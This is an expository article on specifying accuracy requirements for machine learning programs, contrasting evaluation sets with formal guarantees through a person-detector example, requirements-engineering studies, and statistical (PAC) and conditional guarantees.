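# Specifying accuracy requirements for machine learning programs: evaluation sets versus formal guarantees

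## What an accuracy requirement says

An accuracy requirement specifies how often a computer program must give the right answer, and on which inputs. People rarely set an acceptable error rate for most software, since a payroll program that adds wrongly one time in twenty is simply broken. A machine learning program, however, has at least one component that was trained on data rather than written by a programmer. Nobody can list in advance the mistakes such a component will make, so whoever orders or approves the program has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and then find out whether the program stays within that limit.

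Users usually cannot supply a formal specification, which states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. An evaluation set, a collection of examples with known answers, takes its place. A result on that set holds only for the data distribution the set came from, meaning the probabilities of inputs and their correct answers in one particular setting.

### Programs that have a specification

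*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) describes a program by two assertions. The precondition must be true of the inputs before the program starts, and the postcondition must be true of the results when it finishes. The paper's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, counting the subtractions in q and leaving the remainder in r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. Given 17 and 5, the program subtracts three times and stops with q = 3 and r = 2, which meets the postcondition because 17 = 2 + 5 × 3 and 2 is smaller than 5. Hoare proved, without running the program, that the postcondition holds for every pair of nonnegative whole numbers whenever the program finishes.

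Hoare set no precondition, though, so if y is 0 the program subtracts zero forever. The proof still holds because his notation covers only runs that terminate. He called the statement necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, which may require less than the user wanted.

Sorting is a more familiar case. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the specification in one line of logic: for every input list, each element of the output is no larger than the ones after it, and the output is a rearrangement of the input. Without the second condition, a routine that always returned a list of zeros would pass. Real programs can be checked against this specification. When De Gouw and colleagues (2015), in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, tried to prove the main sorting routine of the Java standard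 library correct, they found a bug that makes it crash. They then repaired the routine and proved the new version free of that bug. Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017), in *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, proved the library's other sorting routine correct, although they found that one of the programmers' assertions in its source code was false.

Proofs like these took a great deal of expert labour until AI made them easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the change to the frontier models of late 2025, which can propose proof after proof while a conventional checker rejects the invalid ones. The checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) names writing the specification as the first of two bottlenecks, since a proof against a subtly wrong specification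 leaves the bug in place. Easier proofs therefore help most where somebody can already say what the right answer is.

### A program that has none

*Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) describes a program that reports whether an image contains a person, the kind used in a smart doorbell or an office lighting system. A neural network trained on photographs gives the image a score between 0 and 1, and a hand-written comparison returns "person" if the score is above a threshold.

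Its postcondition also fits on one line: the answer is "person" exactly when the image contains a person. That line is useless to a proof checker, because the input is a grid of numbers and nobody has a formula that picks out the grids with a person in them. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and adds that if we could write such a formula we would probably not need the network. (Why people can recognise a thing and still fail to define it is a question about users more than about logic.)

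People can write rules for labelling images, but the rules differ even between datasets for the same task. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) presents a large public dataset for person detection. It leaves out people who fill less than 5% of the image, and it does not count a painting of a person as a person. Visual Wake Words, the older dataset it replaces, has a cut-off of 0.5%, and *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) uses 2.5%. In an image of 96 by 96 pixels, the size that benchmark uses, the cut-offs are about 461 pixels for Wake Vision, 46 for Visual Wake Words and 230 for MLPerf Tiny. A distant figure of 100 pixels therefore counts as a person only under the Visual Wake Words rule. The right rules depend on the application, and a lighting system and a security camera need different ones. A requirement such as "detects people with 90% accuracy"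 means little until someone has chosen the labelling rules.

### The data distribution and the evaluation set

Even with the labelling rule fixed, the requirement still lacks a counterpart to the precondition, which would describe the images the program will receive. For a learned component, this description is a data distribution, D, which gives a probability to every pair of an image x and its correct answer y. D puts most of its weight on empty porches for a doorbell camera on a quiet street, and on crowds for a camera at a station entrance. Traditional verification shows that a program M satisfies a property P. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) adds the data to this statement for a learned model, so that the task is to show that D and M together satisfy P.

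Nobody has a formula for D either. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) gave this as a reason why formal verification had barely been applied to perception: no one can formally specify the distribution of possible inputs, so there is little to verify against. In practice, people know D only through examples drawn from it.

Builders divide those examples into three parts. The network learns from the training data. Builders use the validation data to choose between versions of the network, for instance to decide when to stop training. They use the evaluation set, also called the test set or held-out set, only to measure accuracy. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that "anything goes on the training set" and that models are ranked on the test set. Wake Vision has 5,760,428 images in its larger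 training set, 18,582 for validation and 55,762 for evaluation.

The test images are kept separate from the training images because a program that memorised its training images would get all of them right but might still get new ones wrong. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the model depends on the training data, so its error on that data is generally a biased estimate of its error on the wider population.

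Inferences from an evaluation set also assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Independence is easy to violate. A thousand video frames of the same visitor on the same doorstep are closer to one independent example than to a thousand. A related problem arises when near-copies appear in both the training and evaluation sets. The MLPerf Tiny benchmark avoids this in its speech recordings by keeping each speaker in only one set, so that a program cannot score well just because it was trained on the same voice. The evaluation set alone cannot confirm that there is one distribution and that it is the one the user cares about.

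### True accuracy and measured accuracy

Write h for the program, so that h(x) is its answer on image x. Its true accuracy on D is the probability that it is right on a new example:

A(h, D) = P[ h(x) = y ], for (x, y) drawn from D.

Its measured accuracy on an evaluation set of n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) is the fraction it got right:

Â(h) = (1/n) × (the number of examples i with h(xᵢ) = yᵢ).

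A test shows only the measured accuracy. Computing it takes n labeled images and a count of the correct predictions, whereas computing the true accuracy would take the probability of every image the camera might capture.

 

Measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy by luck alone. A program with a true accuracy of 90% gets ten images out of ten right about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Larger samples make the difference smaller. As the Dive into Deep Learning chapter points out, once the program is fixed, measuring its error on fresh data is estimating a mean. Each image contributes a 1 or a 0, and the average equals the true accuracy A in expectation. With n images, it typically deviates from A by about the square root of A(1 − A)/n, which is about 0.15 percentage points for 55,762 images and an accuracy near 86%.

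Sampling error is therefore small for a set as large as Wake Vision. The best model that Banbury and colleagues trained on it scored 85.72% on the Wake Vision evaluation set and 89.34% on the one from Visual Wake Words. This gap of 3.6 points is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The two figures can both be correct because they estimate different quantities. The sets contain different photographs and use different rules for what counts as a person.

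The mix of cases matters as much as the photographs do. The Wake Vision evaluation set was built so that half of its images contain a person. Suppose a program is right on 80% of images with a person and 92% of images without one. Its accuracy on an even mix is 86%. If 5% of a camera's frames contain a person, its accuracy on those frames is 91.4%, while a program that always answers "no person" is right 95% of the time.

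Label errors also distort measured accuracy, which is the rate at which a program's outputs agree with the labels. After having a set manually relabelled, Banbury and colleagues checked a random 500 images and estimated that 2.2% of the labels were still wrong. A flawless program would therefore score about 97.8%. On Visual Wake Words, where they estimate that 7.8% of labels are wrong, it would score about 92%. Neither set, as it stands, can be used to confirm that a program meets a 99% accuracy requirement.

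NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because they must account for the choice of test questions. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

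### Three claims of different strength

Suppose the doorbell's maker announces that the person detector has met its accuracy requirement. The announcement could mean any of the following:

- The program was right on these n examples.
- The program is right on at least 95% of examples from distribution D, with 95% confidence.
- The program is right on every input in region R.

A statement that a program was right on n examples describes only past results, and it assumes only that the labels are correct. Passing a reasonable variety of test cases does not show that a program will always work, though Hoare described programmers in 1969 who believed it did. Requirements to be right on a fixed set of examples are still common, in a softer form that allows some errors. The 2021 MLPerf Tiny rules required entrants in the stricter of two divisions to reach at least 80% accuracy on a named person-detection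 dataset, where the reference model reached about 86%. This requirement is sensible for comparing chips on the same task, but meeting it does not establish how the program would do on other images, even images of the same kind.

The claim about 95% of examples from D is a statistical guarantee with two separate 95% figures. One means that at most 5% of new examples may go wrong, a limit usually written ε. The other allows a 5% probability, written δ, that the sample was a lucky one and the guarantee is false. In Bastani's formulation, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the program is right on a new example with probability at least 1 − ε.

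Such a guarantee doesn't specify which images the program may get wrong. All the errors could be on images of people far from the camera, and something like this does happen. Banbury and colleagues scored models trained on Wake Vision by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed people and false alarms. The average was 0.91 for people close to the camera and 0.59 for people far away. The guarantee also stops applying if D changes. Requiring 95% accuracy on every possible distribution would mean requiring the program never to be wrong, because if it gets even one image wrong, its accuracy is zero on the distribution that puts all its weight on that image. Wing argues that nobody should want a proof over arbitrary distributions, because a model is only meant to work for those that arise in the real world.

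Under a formal guarantee, the program is right on every input in R. The guarantee has no failure probability and needs no sample, but someone has to define R and know the correct answer for every input in it. For images, R is often the neighbourhood of one labelled photograph. Bollig states the property as robustness, meaning that if two images differ by less than a set amount, the program must give both the same answer. A proof of robustness shows that the answers match, but it shows they are correct only if the answer on the original photograph was right and no change within the limit could alter the correct answer.

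These regions contain far more images than an evaluation set, but they cover only a tiny fraction of all possible images. If each pixel in a 96 by 96 greyscale image with 256 shades can change by at most one shade, the region holds up to about 10^4,397 images, compared with 55,762 in the Wake Vision evaluation set. Yet all the images in the region look the same to a person, and there are about 10^22,194 possible images of that size. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed a more varied region, consisting of every scene that a driving simulator or similar tool could generate. A proof over that region would not establish how closely the simulated scenes resemble real streets.

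The formal guarantee gives a lower bound on accuracy. If the program is right everywhere in R, its true accuracy on D is at least the probability that an example from D lands in R. For a fully verified sorting routine, R contains every permitted input, so that probability is 1 and the accuracy is 100% whatever lists users give it. For the doorbell, the chance that tomorrow's visitor matches an old photograph to within one shade at every pixel is practically zero, and so is the lower bound. The proof may still be worth having as protection against small disturbances of a known image.

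## Finding out what users need when they cannot define it

The owner of a doorbell camera can tell at once whether a photograph shows a person, but could not write a rule that decides this for every photograph. Requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out and recording what a system must do, therefore has to start from judgements about individual cases.

### Why nobody supplies the definition

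Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) argue in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that a formal specification is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to write for a task that imitates human perception. The difficulty is that people recognise a person, a cat or a rude email without knowing what criteria they use. The paper does not extend this claim to every task a neural network might do. A network that sorts lists, for example, has much the same specification as a hand-written sorting routine.

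Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, add that this inability is the reason for using machine learning. A more diligent customer would not overcome it. A programmer given a specification of sorting must still find a way to produce a sorted list, but a formula for recognising people would probably make the network unnecessary, as Bollig noted of dogs and cats.

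Even a customer who could define "person" would still have to say how bad each mistake is. Andrew Ng's letter *Developing AI Products Part 3* gives the example of a self-driving car, which may be acceptable if it gently bumps a traffic cone once every million miles, but not if it hits a pedestrian at 20 miles per hour every thousand miles. Few people would dispute either judgment, but it is harder to say how many missed diagnoses of a minor disease a hospital should accept, or which diseases count as minor. In an office with automatic lights, the manager who pays for electricity and the employee left in the dark will disagree about how bad it is when the system fails to detect someone, and probably neither has ever put a number on it.

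Customers also do not know what accuracy is achievable. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, cite a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which requirements engineering ranked as the most difficult activity in building machine learning systems. Ishikawa and Yoshioka pointed out that achievable accuracy cannot be estimated in advance. A customer who asks for 99% accuracy may be asking for something cheap, expensive or impossible, and the builder cannot tell which without data and a trial model.

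### What projects write down

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. One said that customers do not understand the performance measures. Vogelsang and Borg concluded that data scientists were making many decisions that required knowledge of the customer's business. Four interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, and they interviewed no customers.

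Later and larger studies agree. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an international survey of practitioners, found unclear goals and low customer engagement among the main problems. Practitioners most often recorded requirements in notebooks, files that mix code with its results and some commentary, where few customers would look. Villamizar, Escovedo and Kalinowski catalogued the research on the subject in a 2021 mapping study. According to Alenezi's *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), they found that conventional techniques for eliciting and specifying requirements transfer poorly to machine learning, and that researchers had done little to evaluate the proposed replacements.

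*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) follows one project over 15 months through its records, rather than relying on people's memories alone. Brazil's national participation platform had collected more than 60,000 proposals from citizens, and a team was building a classifier to sort them by theme. The researchers gathered all 43 of the project's artefacts, including code changes, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes, and interviewed six people who had worked on it or commissioned it. The project had no specification, but the researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from the artefacts. The team had stated only 38 of these in an issue or a meeting note, including none of the 17 criteria for whether the project was a success.

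The list of themes mattered most, but nobody was responsible for it. A draft dictionary of categories went back and forth between the government body, the team and the moderators. When it seemed nearly done, the response was "that's not at all what I want". The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that federal agencies already used. The director on the government side considered it only the best one available, and criticised it for using the administration's language rather than that of citizens.

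Nobody set a threshold either. A political scientist on the project expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that they had never defined one. Engineers could present F1 scores, but the stakeholders could not tell from these what the result meant. When domain experts looked at a sample, they judged the classification "still very far off", so the team knew it had to keep working but not when it could stop.

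The figure of 38 out of 95 deserves some caution. The first author was an engineer on the team, conducted the interviews and did most of the reconstruction, and someone else might have divided the requirements differently. The figure also comes from a single public-sector project. The more useful finding is probably that stakeholders could reject a bad category when they saw it, even if they could not say what a good one was.

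### Questions that users can answer

Users who cannot define "person" can still answer narrower questions about their own work. Suppose an office wants to control its lights with the person detector instead of its current motion sensors.

The conversation can start with what happens after the program gives its answer. Say the camera takes a picture every ten seconds and the lights go out after ten minutes, or 60 pictures, without a detection. If the program misses a person in one picture out of five, and the misses are independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row is about 10^−42. In practice the misses are not independent, because the program may miss somebody half hidden behind a monitor in all 60 pictures. The manager needs the lights to stay on while anyone is in the room, and accuracy on single pictures is a poor guide to whether they will. Accuracy on single pictures matters more for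 a doorbell, which may get only one or two usable pictures of a visitor.

Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of the component, because people can often specify the system precisely. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from obstacles whenever it is moving can be written in one line of logic, even though "obstacle" has no definition in pixels. The Brazilian team had evaluated its classifier before anyone decided how a service would display the results. At one point the product team expected three categories with a score for each, but received one category with three scores.

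Vogelsang and Borg advise asking whether false alarms and misses are equally bad. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pictures from a doorbell camera show a person. The program from the earlier example, which is right on 80% of pictures with a person and 92% of those without, misses 10 people and raises 76 false alarms. A program that always answers "no person" misses all 50 and raises no false alarms. If every error counts the same, the second program scores better, with 50 errors against 86, even though it is useless. If the owner would accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss, each miss counts as ten false alarms, and the first program scores better, with a total of 176 against 500. The totals are equal when a miss is 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, so an owner who can say only that a miss is "at least twice as bad" has given enough information to choose the first program. The answer also guides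 the later choice of metric and threshold. For businesses, OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* suggests judging evaluation results by their impact in dollars.

A program can be accurate on average and still fail some people, so users need to say which groups of cases worry them. Ng calls these groups slices and recommends setting a required level of performance for each. In the office, the slices might be wheelchair users, people at the far desks and cleaners who work at night. Complaints about the old sensors are a good place to look for more slices.

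Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, show what can happen when a requirement omits slices. They tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, using a pedestrian detector trained on a general collection of photographs. The requirement was to always detect pedestrians. With weather and clothing held fixed, the detector was fairly stable on adults but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut the collision rate in those scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather. A quick fix with 50 labelled failures barely helped. It helps to name a slice early, while there is still time to collect that much data.

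Users can also describe how well their current system works, which provides a baseline. If the motion sensors leave someone in the dark twice a week, a detector that does so once a month is an improvement, whatever its accuracy on single pictures. A baseline can also temper inflated expectations. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at a Brazilian cybersecurity company where the first scam-message classifier to go live already outperformed the existing solution. Participants said that having a working model early had spared them the usual "search for 99% accuracy". A human baseline needs more care because, as Ng points out, physicians themselves often misdiagnose some illnesses, so matching their accuracy on those illnesses would be a low bar.

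The most productive step may be to show users difficult examples and ask them to label each one. For the office, these could include a reflection in a window, a portrait on the wall, a coat over a chair, a hand at the edge of the frame and someone in the corridor behind a glass partition. The manager will probably say that the person in the corridor does not count, since the lights should not come on for them, but a security guard may well disagree. It helps to have two people label the pictures separately, because their disagreements show where a rule is missing. Each disagreement they settle becomes a line in the labelling instructions, such as the size below which a distant figure no longer counts. Anthropic similarly argues that two engineers can read the same specification for an AI agent and interpret edge cases differently, and that a set of test cases resolves the ambiguity.

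Examples can also bring out requirements that nobody thought to mention. When the interviewer in the Brazilian study showed the government director a table of classified proposals, the director asked why each had only one tag, since almost every proposal touches several policies. Ferreira and colleagues note that the director had raised the point before and the interviewer may have influenced the reaction.

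The remaining questions are about where the camera hangs, what the room looks like at different hours, and what may block or dirty the lens. It is easy to overlook that the office lights are off when the first person walks in, so the detector has to work in the dark, which daytime photographs would never test. Users also have to say which conditions are out of scope. Bennaceur and colleagues treated extreme fog as outside the braking system's intended conditions, but counted failures in 50% fog because a car could plausibly encounter it.

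None of this shows the customer what is achievable. To find that out, Romao and colleagues' project followed the specification workshop with a check of the available data and some trial models, all within two weeks. The company's business owner said that projects without the data check were "doomed to failure". The evidence for the method is thin, since it consists of the opinions of twelve participants in a project that one of the researchers helped to run. The business owner also said that no method had ever solved the unpredictability of machine learning work. Ng tells engineers to expect the specification to change as the team learns what is possible.

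### Examples, rubrics and thresholds as the specification

A company that wants a language model to answer its customers has the same problem on a larger scale, because a question can have thousands of acceptable answers. By 2026 many teams had stopped looking for a definition and treated the evaluation itself as the requirement. OpenAI compares evaluations to product requirement documents, since both make vague goals explicit. Alenezi gives the idea a formal definition. An evaluation-led specification is a triple

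S = (D_eval, {m₁, …, m_J}, {τ₁, …, τ_J}),

where D_eval is a curated set of examples, each m is a measure such as accuracy or response time, and each τ is the limit for that measure. The specification accepts a system if its results on D_eval meet every limit. For the office, D_eval might be 2,000 labelled pictures, with one limit on the share of people missed and another on the share of empty rooms the program lights up.

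Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* contrasts a bad criterion, that a model should "classify sentiments well", with a good one. The good one specifies a held-out set of 10,000 varied Twitter posts and requires an F1 score of at least 0.85, 99.5% non-toxic outputs and 95% of responses within 200 milliseconds. It also requires that 90% of errors cause inconvenience rather than egregious harm, and a note adds that a real project would have to define those terms. The numbers make the criterion testable, but defining its terms still takes some judgement.

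Long answers rarely match a reference word for word, so teams grade them with rubrics, lists of criteria that a person or another model checks one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics as turning implicit judgements of quality into separate standards that different evaluators can apply consistently. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared rubrics written for each query with coarser ones on HealthBench, a set of medical queries with criteria written by physicians. The judging models often judged that good and bad answers alike satisfied the coarse rubrics, which produced many ties. *ExecRubrics* (2026) converts rubrics into programs that score an answer with no model or human involved, and the best of these outperformed ordinary written rubrics on three benchmarks. Such programs regain some of the precision of a conventional specification,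 but the only evidence that they measure quality is their agreement with human preferences on examples.

A finite set of examples is compatible with many different rules, so it doesn't cover cases that nobody thought of, as a definition would. If every labelled person in the office set fills more than 5% of the frame, the labels fit the cut-offs of all three person-detection datasets described earlier, so they don't settle whether a figure of 100 pixels counts. Read literally, Alenezi's definition would even accept a program that had memorised the answers to D_eval and guessed at everything else. Drawing conclusions about new inputs from the examples requires assuming that they are a fair sample of the inputs the program will receive. A proof of correctness is also impossible for most inputs, because no right answer has been stated for them.

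Mistakes are also harder to find in labelled examples than in a written rule. Anyone who reads "people who fill less than 5% of the image do not count" can object to it. In a set of 2,000 labelled pictures, the same decision is spread across dozens of labels, and a reader cannot easily tell whether a label was deliberate or a mistake. The written labelling instructions are therefore worth keeping with the examples.

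Many of these sets are small as well. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes "golden sets" of 50 to 200 cases, which developers choose to cover known kinds of failure and run after every change. Its own test suites had 30 cases per task, which it says is not enough to estimate reliability in production. Since developers pick the cases for their difficulty, even a much larger golden set would not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. It can still serve its purpose of catching changes that break something.

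### How much can be specified after all

Some researchers think the case against specification is overstated. People can state properties that any acceptable person detector should have, even though nobody can define a person in pixels. Seshia and colleagues list several kinds of properties. A car detector should give the same answer when the car moves to another part of the picture. A loan program that approves one applicant should also approve an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income. Developers can check such properties without knowing the right answer for any particular input.

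Hu and colleagues built a requirement from a principle that most users would accept: if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the program's. To make it testable they had to measure how much change people tolerate. They took photographs with and without cars and altered them in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise. About 2,000 participants took part, and five people judged each picture after seeing it for a fifth of a second. The size of a change is

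Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is a standard measure of how much of the original picture's quality survives. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the picture, count as 0. The tolerated range ends where human performance drops significantly, which for frost was at Δ = 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a program's accuracy on pictures with up to that much frost must be at least its accuracy on the originals. Local robustness, the property that verification tools usually prove instead, covers only changes that people barely notice.

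None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet50, a widely used network, was 0.45 percentage points less accurate on images with added noise than on the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. The test adds 1.645 standard deviations to the gap, giving about 1.45 points, and passes a network only if the total is zero or less. Even a network that lost no accuracy would therefore fail about 95% of the time. ResNet50 did not demonstrate human tolerance, but this result does not show that it lacks it. The gaps were larger for the networks tested on CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution images, at about 2 to 5 points for frost.

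The requirement compares a program's accuracy before and after an image is altered, so a bad program can satisfy it. In the paper's illustration, ResNet50 recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness, and passes. The user still needs a separate requirement for accuracy on unaltered pictures. The thresholds are also specific to one task and one kind of image. For example, the threshold for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10. An office that wanted such a requirement would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras. This is feasible, because by the paper's estimate the viewing takes about 1,000 seconds for each kind of change, compared with about 600,000 seconds for labelling a typical training set.

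Goal models, which break a broad aim into smaller ones and record what each depends on, specify a different part of the problem. Bennaceur and colleagues use the relation

D, S ⊨ R,

meaning that if the assumptions D about the environment hold, a system built to specification S satisfies the requirement R. For the braking system, R is that pedestrians can cross safely, and D includes the assumption that they are visible. When a test fails, the team has to decide which letter to change. It can improve the system, make the requirement more precise, or state openly that the system is not for use in thick fog.

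A system can be improved without improving its detector. When the researchers made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%, collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% of runs (2 of 25) without retraining. The result comes from a small number of simulated runs, and the method finds failures only among the conditions somebody thought to vary. But users can read the method's assumptions and disagree with them.

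Existing documentation can supply some of this material. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, examined 20 documents describing published models and datasets. They found a significant amount of information about intended uses, limits and performance that they could rewrite as structured requirements. They had looked for good examples, so an average document may contain less.

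A quality model can remind a team to ask about properties it has overlooked. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 attributes, including response time, robustness, fairness and privacy, in seven categories. Lewis and colleagues also asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test. The practitioners named measures of predictive quality, especially accuracy, far more often than anything else, which suggests that teams need the reminder. The model's entry for accuracy is "functional correctness", defined as a component's ability to meet the correctness requirements derived from the system around it. Somebody still has to supply those requirements, and one of the difficulties practitioners mentioned most often was establishing the right answers to test against.

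## Writing the requirement as a measurable statement

Suppose the doorbell's maker has interviewed its customers, settled the labelling rules and written in the specification, "The system shall be 95% accurate." Two engineers could test the same detector against this requirement and reach opposite conclusions, because it doesn't specify what to count, which images to use, or how sure the maker has to be of the result.

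### Rewriting "95% accurate"

Writing a measurable requirement starts with choosing the metric. For example, a doorbell camera on a busy road might take 10,000 images, of which only 200 (2%) contain a person because passing cars also trigger it. A detector finds the person in 190 of those 200 images and raises false alarms on 490 of the other 9,800. It is right on 9,500 images, so its accuracy is 95%. Its recall, the share of images with a person that it flags, is also 95%, but its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is only 28%. An owner who checks every alert will find nobody there nearly three times out of four.

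| Measure | This detector | A detector that never fires | A detector that always fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% | 2% |
| Recall | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | 28% | undefined | 2% |

Once again, the detector that never fires has the highest accuracy. Owners who mind a miss far more than a false alarm care mainly about recall, so the maker can begin with "The detector shall report a person in at least 95% of the images that contain one." A detector that always fires would satisfy this, so the requirement also needs a limit on false alarms. A limit of 5% would allow the 490 false alarms in the example. A limit of 1% would allow 98, so about two in three alerts would be real.

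The maker next has to define the population, since "images" could mean photographs from the web or images from the product. Even among product images, someone who waits at the door for a minute may appear in dozens and a courier in two, so counting every image gives more weight to people who linger. The maker could instead randomly select one image from each time the motion sensor triggers, across all doorbells in use, over a full year.

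An average over that population can hide poor accuracy on part of it. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, gives the example of a car's pedestrian detector with a recall of 95% on sunny days and 80% on snowy ones. If nine in ten pedestrians in the test appear on sunny days and the rest on snowy ones, overall recall is 93.5%. The detector would meet a requirement of 90% overall recall, although it misses one pedestrian in five in the snow. Kawamoto instead requires recall above 90% in every listed situation.

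A requirement can also limit the difference between slices. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, present software in which users build such requirements from named metrics and groups. For a program that decides on loans, a user might enter

|PR(men) − PR(women)| − 0.15 ≤ 0,

where PR is the share of a group that gets a positive decision. The two shares may then differ by at most 15 percentage points. A limit on the gap works best alongside a minimum for each group, since a person detector that missed half of all adults and half of all children would have no gap at all.

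The threshold on the network's score is easy to leave out of the requirement. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 produces more misses and fewer false alarms, so a test result at one threshold does not apply at the other. If the app gives owners a sensitivity slider, the requirement has to specify which setting it applies to.

That leaves the error limit ε and the failure probability δ. The maker has already chosen error limits of 5% for misses and 1% for false alarms. δ limits the chance that a lucky sample passes a detector that breaks one of them. The finished requirement might read:

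> At the default threshold, the detector shall miss at most 5% of people by day, 5% of people by night and 5% of children, and raise false alarms on at most 1% of images without a person. These limits apply to one randomly chosen image from each motion trigger, on all doorbells in use over a full year, labelled under version 3 of the labelling rules. The maker shall check the limits on a labelled sample, using a test that has at most a 5% chance of passing a detector that breaks any of them.

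The statement contains four limits, and the test for each can give the wrong result. If each had a δ of 5%, the chance that at least one of the four guarantees is false could be as high as 20%. Giving each a δ of 1.25% keeps that chance to at most 5%. These choices also determine how many labelled images the test needs. For some products, the law sets some of the numbers.

### Implication and conditional guarantees

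Bastani distinguishes two guarantees that an engineer could easily confuse when writing "the detector finds people 95% of the time". An implication guarantee limits how often the rule "if the image contains a person, the detector reports one" fails, counted over all images:

P[ y = person ⇒ h(x) = person ] ≥ 1 − ε.

In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so every image of an empty porch counts as a success. A conditional guarantee counts only the images that contain a person:

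P[ h(x) = person | y = person ] ≥ 1 − ε.

On the busy road, a detector that never reports a person breaks the rule only on the 2% of images that contain one. It therefore scores 98% on the implication requirement, which meets the 95% threshold, but 0% on the conditional requirement.

The conditional and implication requirements are related by p, the share of images that contain a person. If the detector misses a fraction m of people, the rule fails on a fraction p × m of all images. When p is 2%, a detector that misses everyone fails on only 2% of images, so it still meets an implication limit of 5%. To keep the miss rate at 5% through an implication requirement, the maker would have to set the limit at 0.1% and change it whenever p changed. At a station entrance where 80% of images contain people, an implication limit of 5% allows a miss rate of 6.25%, which is close to the conditional requirement.

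The conditional guarantee is usually what the owner of a doorbell wants, but it takes more work to test. The maker would have to label about 50,000 random images from the busy road to find 1,000 that contain a person. The implication guarantee suits cases where the total number of failures matters, such as when somebody has to deal with each one. Its failure rates are also easier to add up across the parts of a larger program, because they are all shares of the same population.

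Neither inequality mentions δ yet. When a procedure uses a random labelled sample Z to produce a detector h_Z, the full conditional guarantee has one probability inside another:

P_Z( P[ h_Z(x) = person | y = person ] ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new images, and the outer one is over the samples that the maker might have drawn. Researchers call such a guarantee probably approximately correct, or PAC, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. If both are 5% and a thousand makers each draw their own sample and follow the procedure, we should expect at most about 50 to get a detector that misses more than 5% of people, and a maker cannot tell from its own sample whether it is one of them.

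### Why some requirements can always be met

It would be convenient if theory could promise in advance that training will produce a detector good enough to pass. Training selects one function from the family that the network can compute with different weights. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from samples, compares that function with the best one in the family:

error(trained) ≤ error(best in family) + gap.

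For suitable families and training methods, the gap between the trained model's error and that of the best function in the family shrinks as the training data grow. But the theory sets no limit on the best function's error, so, as Bastani explains, it cannot guarantee that the best available model is good. Suppose many porches are so dark that every detector in the family is wrong on at least 12% of night images. Ten times as much training data may bring the trained detector's error closer to 12%, but never down to 5%. An evaluation set could measure this error reliably, but the maker would still have no detector that meets the requirement.

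If the requirement limits only misses and the program may raise false alarms, at least one setting satisfies it, however poor the network is. With the threshold at 0, the detector reports a person in every image and misses nobody. The maker then looks for the setting that meets the requirement with the fewest false alarms. With a bad network, the resulting detector meets the limit on misses but raises so many false alarms that it is too annoying to use. The procedure gives no guarantee about false alarms, so the maker has to measure them to find this out.

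Similarly, a program that may answer "unknown" can meet any limit on wrong answers over all images by answering "unknown" every time. The requirement must therefore also set a minimum share of images that the program must answer, and nobody can promise in advance that a given network will reach it.

The doorbell requirement above limits both misses and false alarms, so it may be impossible to satisfy. Hoag and colleagues' software trains a model on one part of the data and tests it against the user's inequalities on another part. If the model fails the test, or there is too little data to reach the required confidence, the software returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

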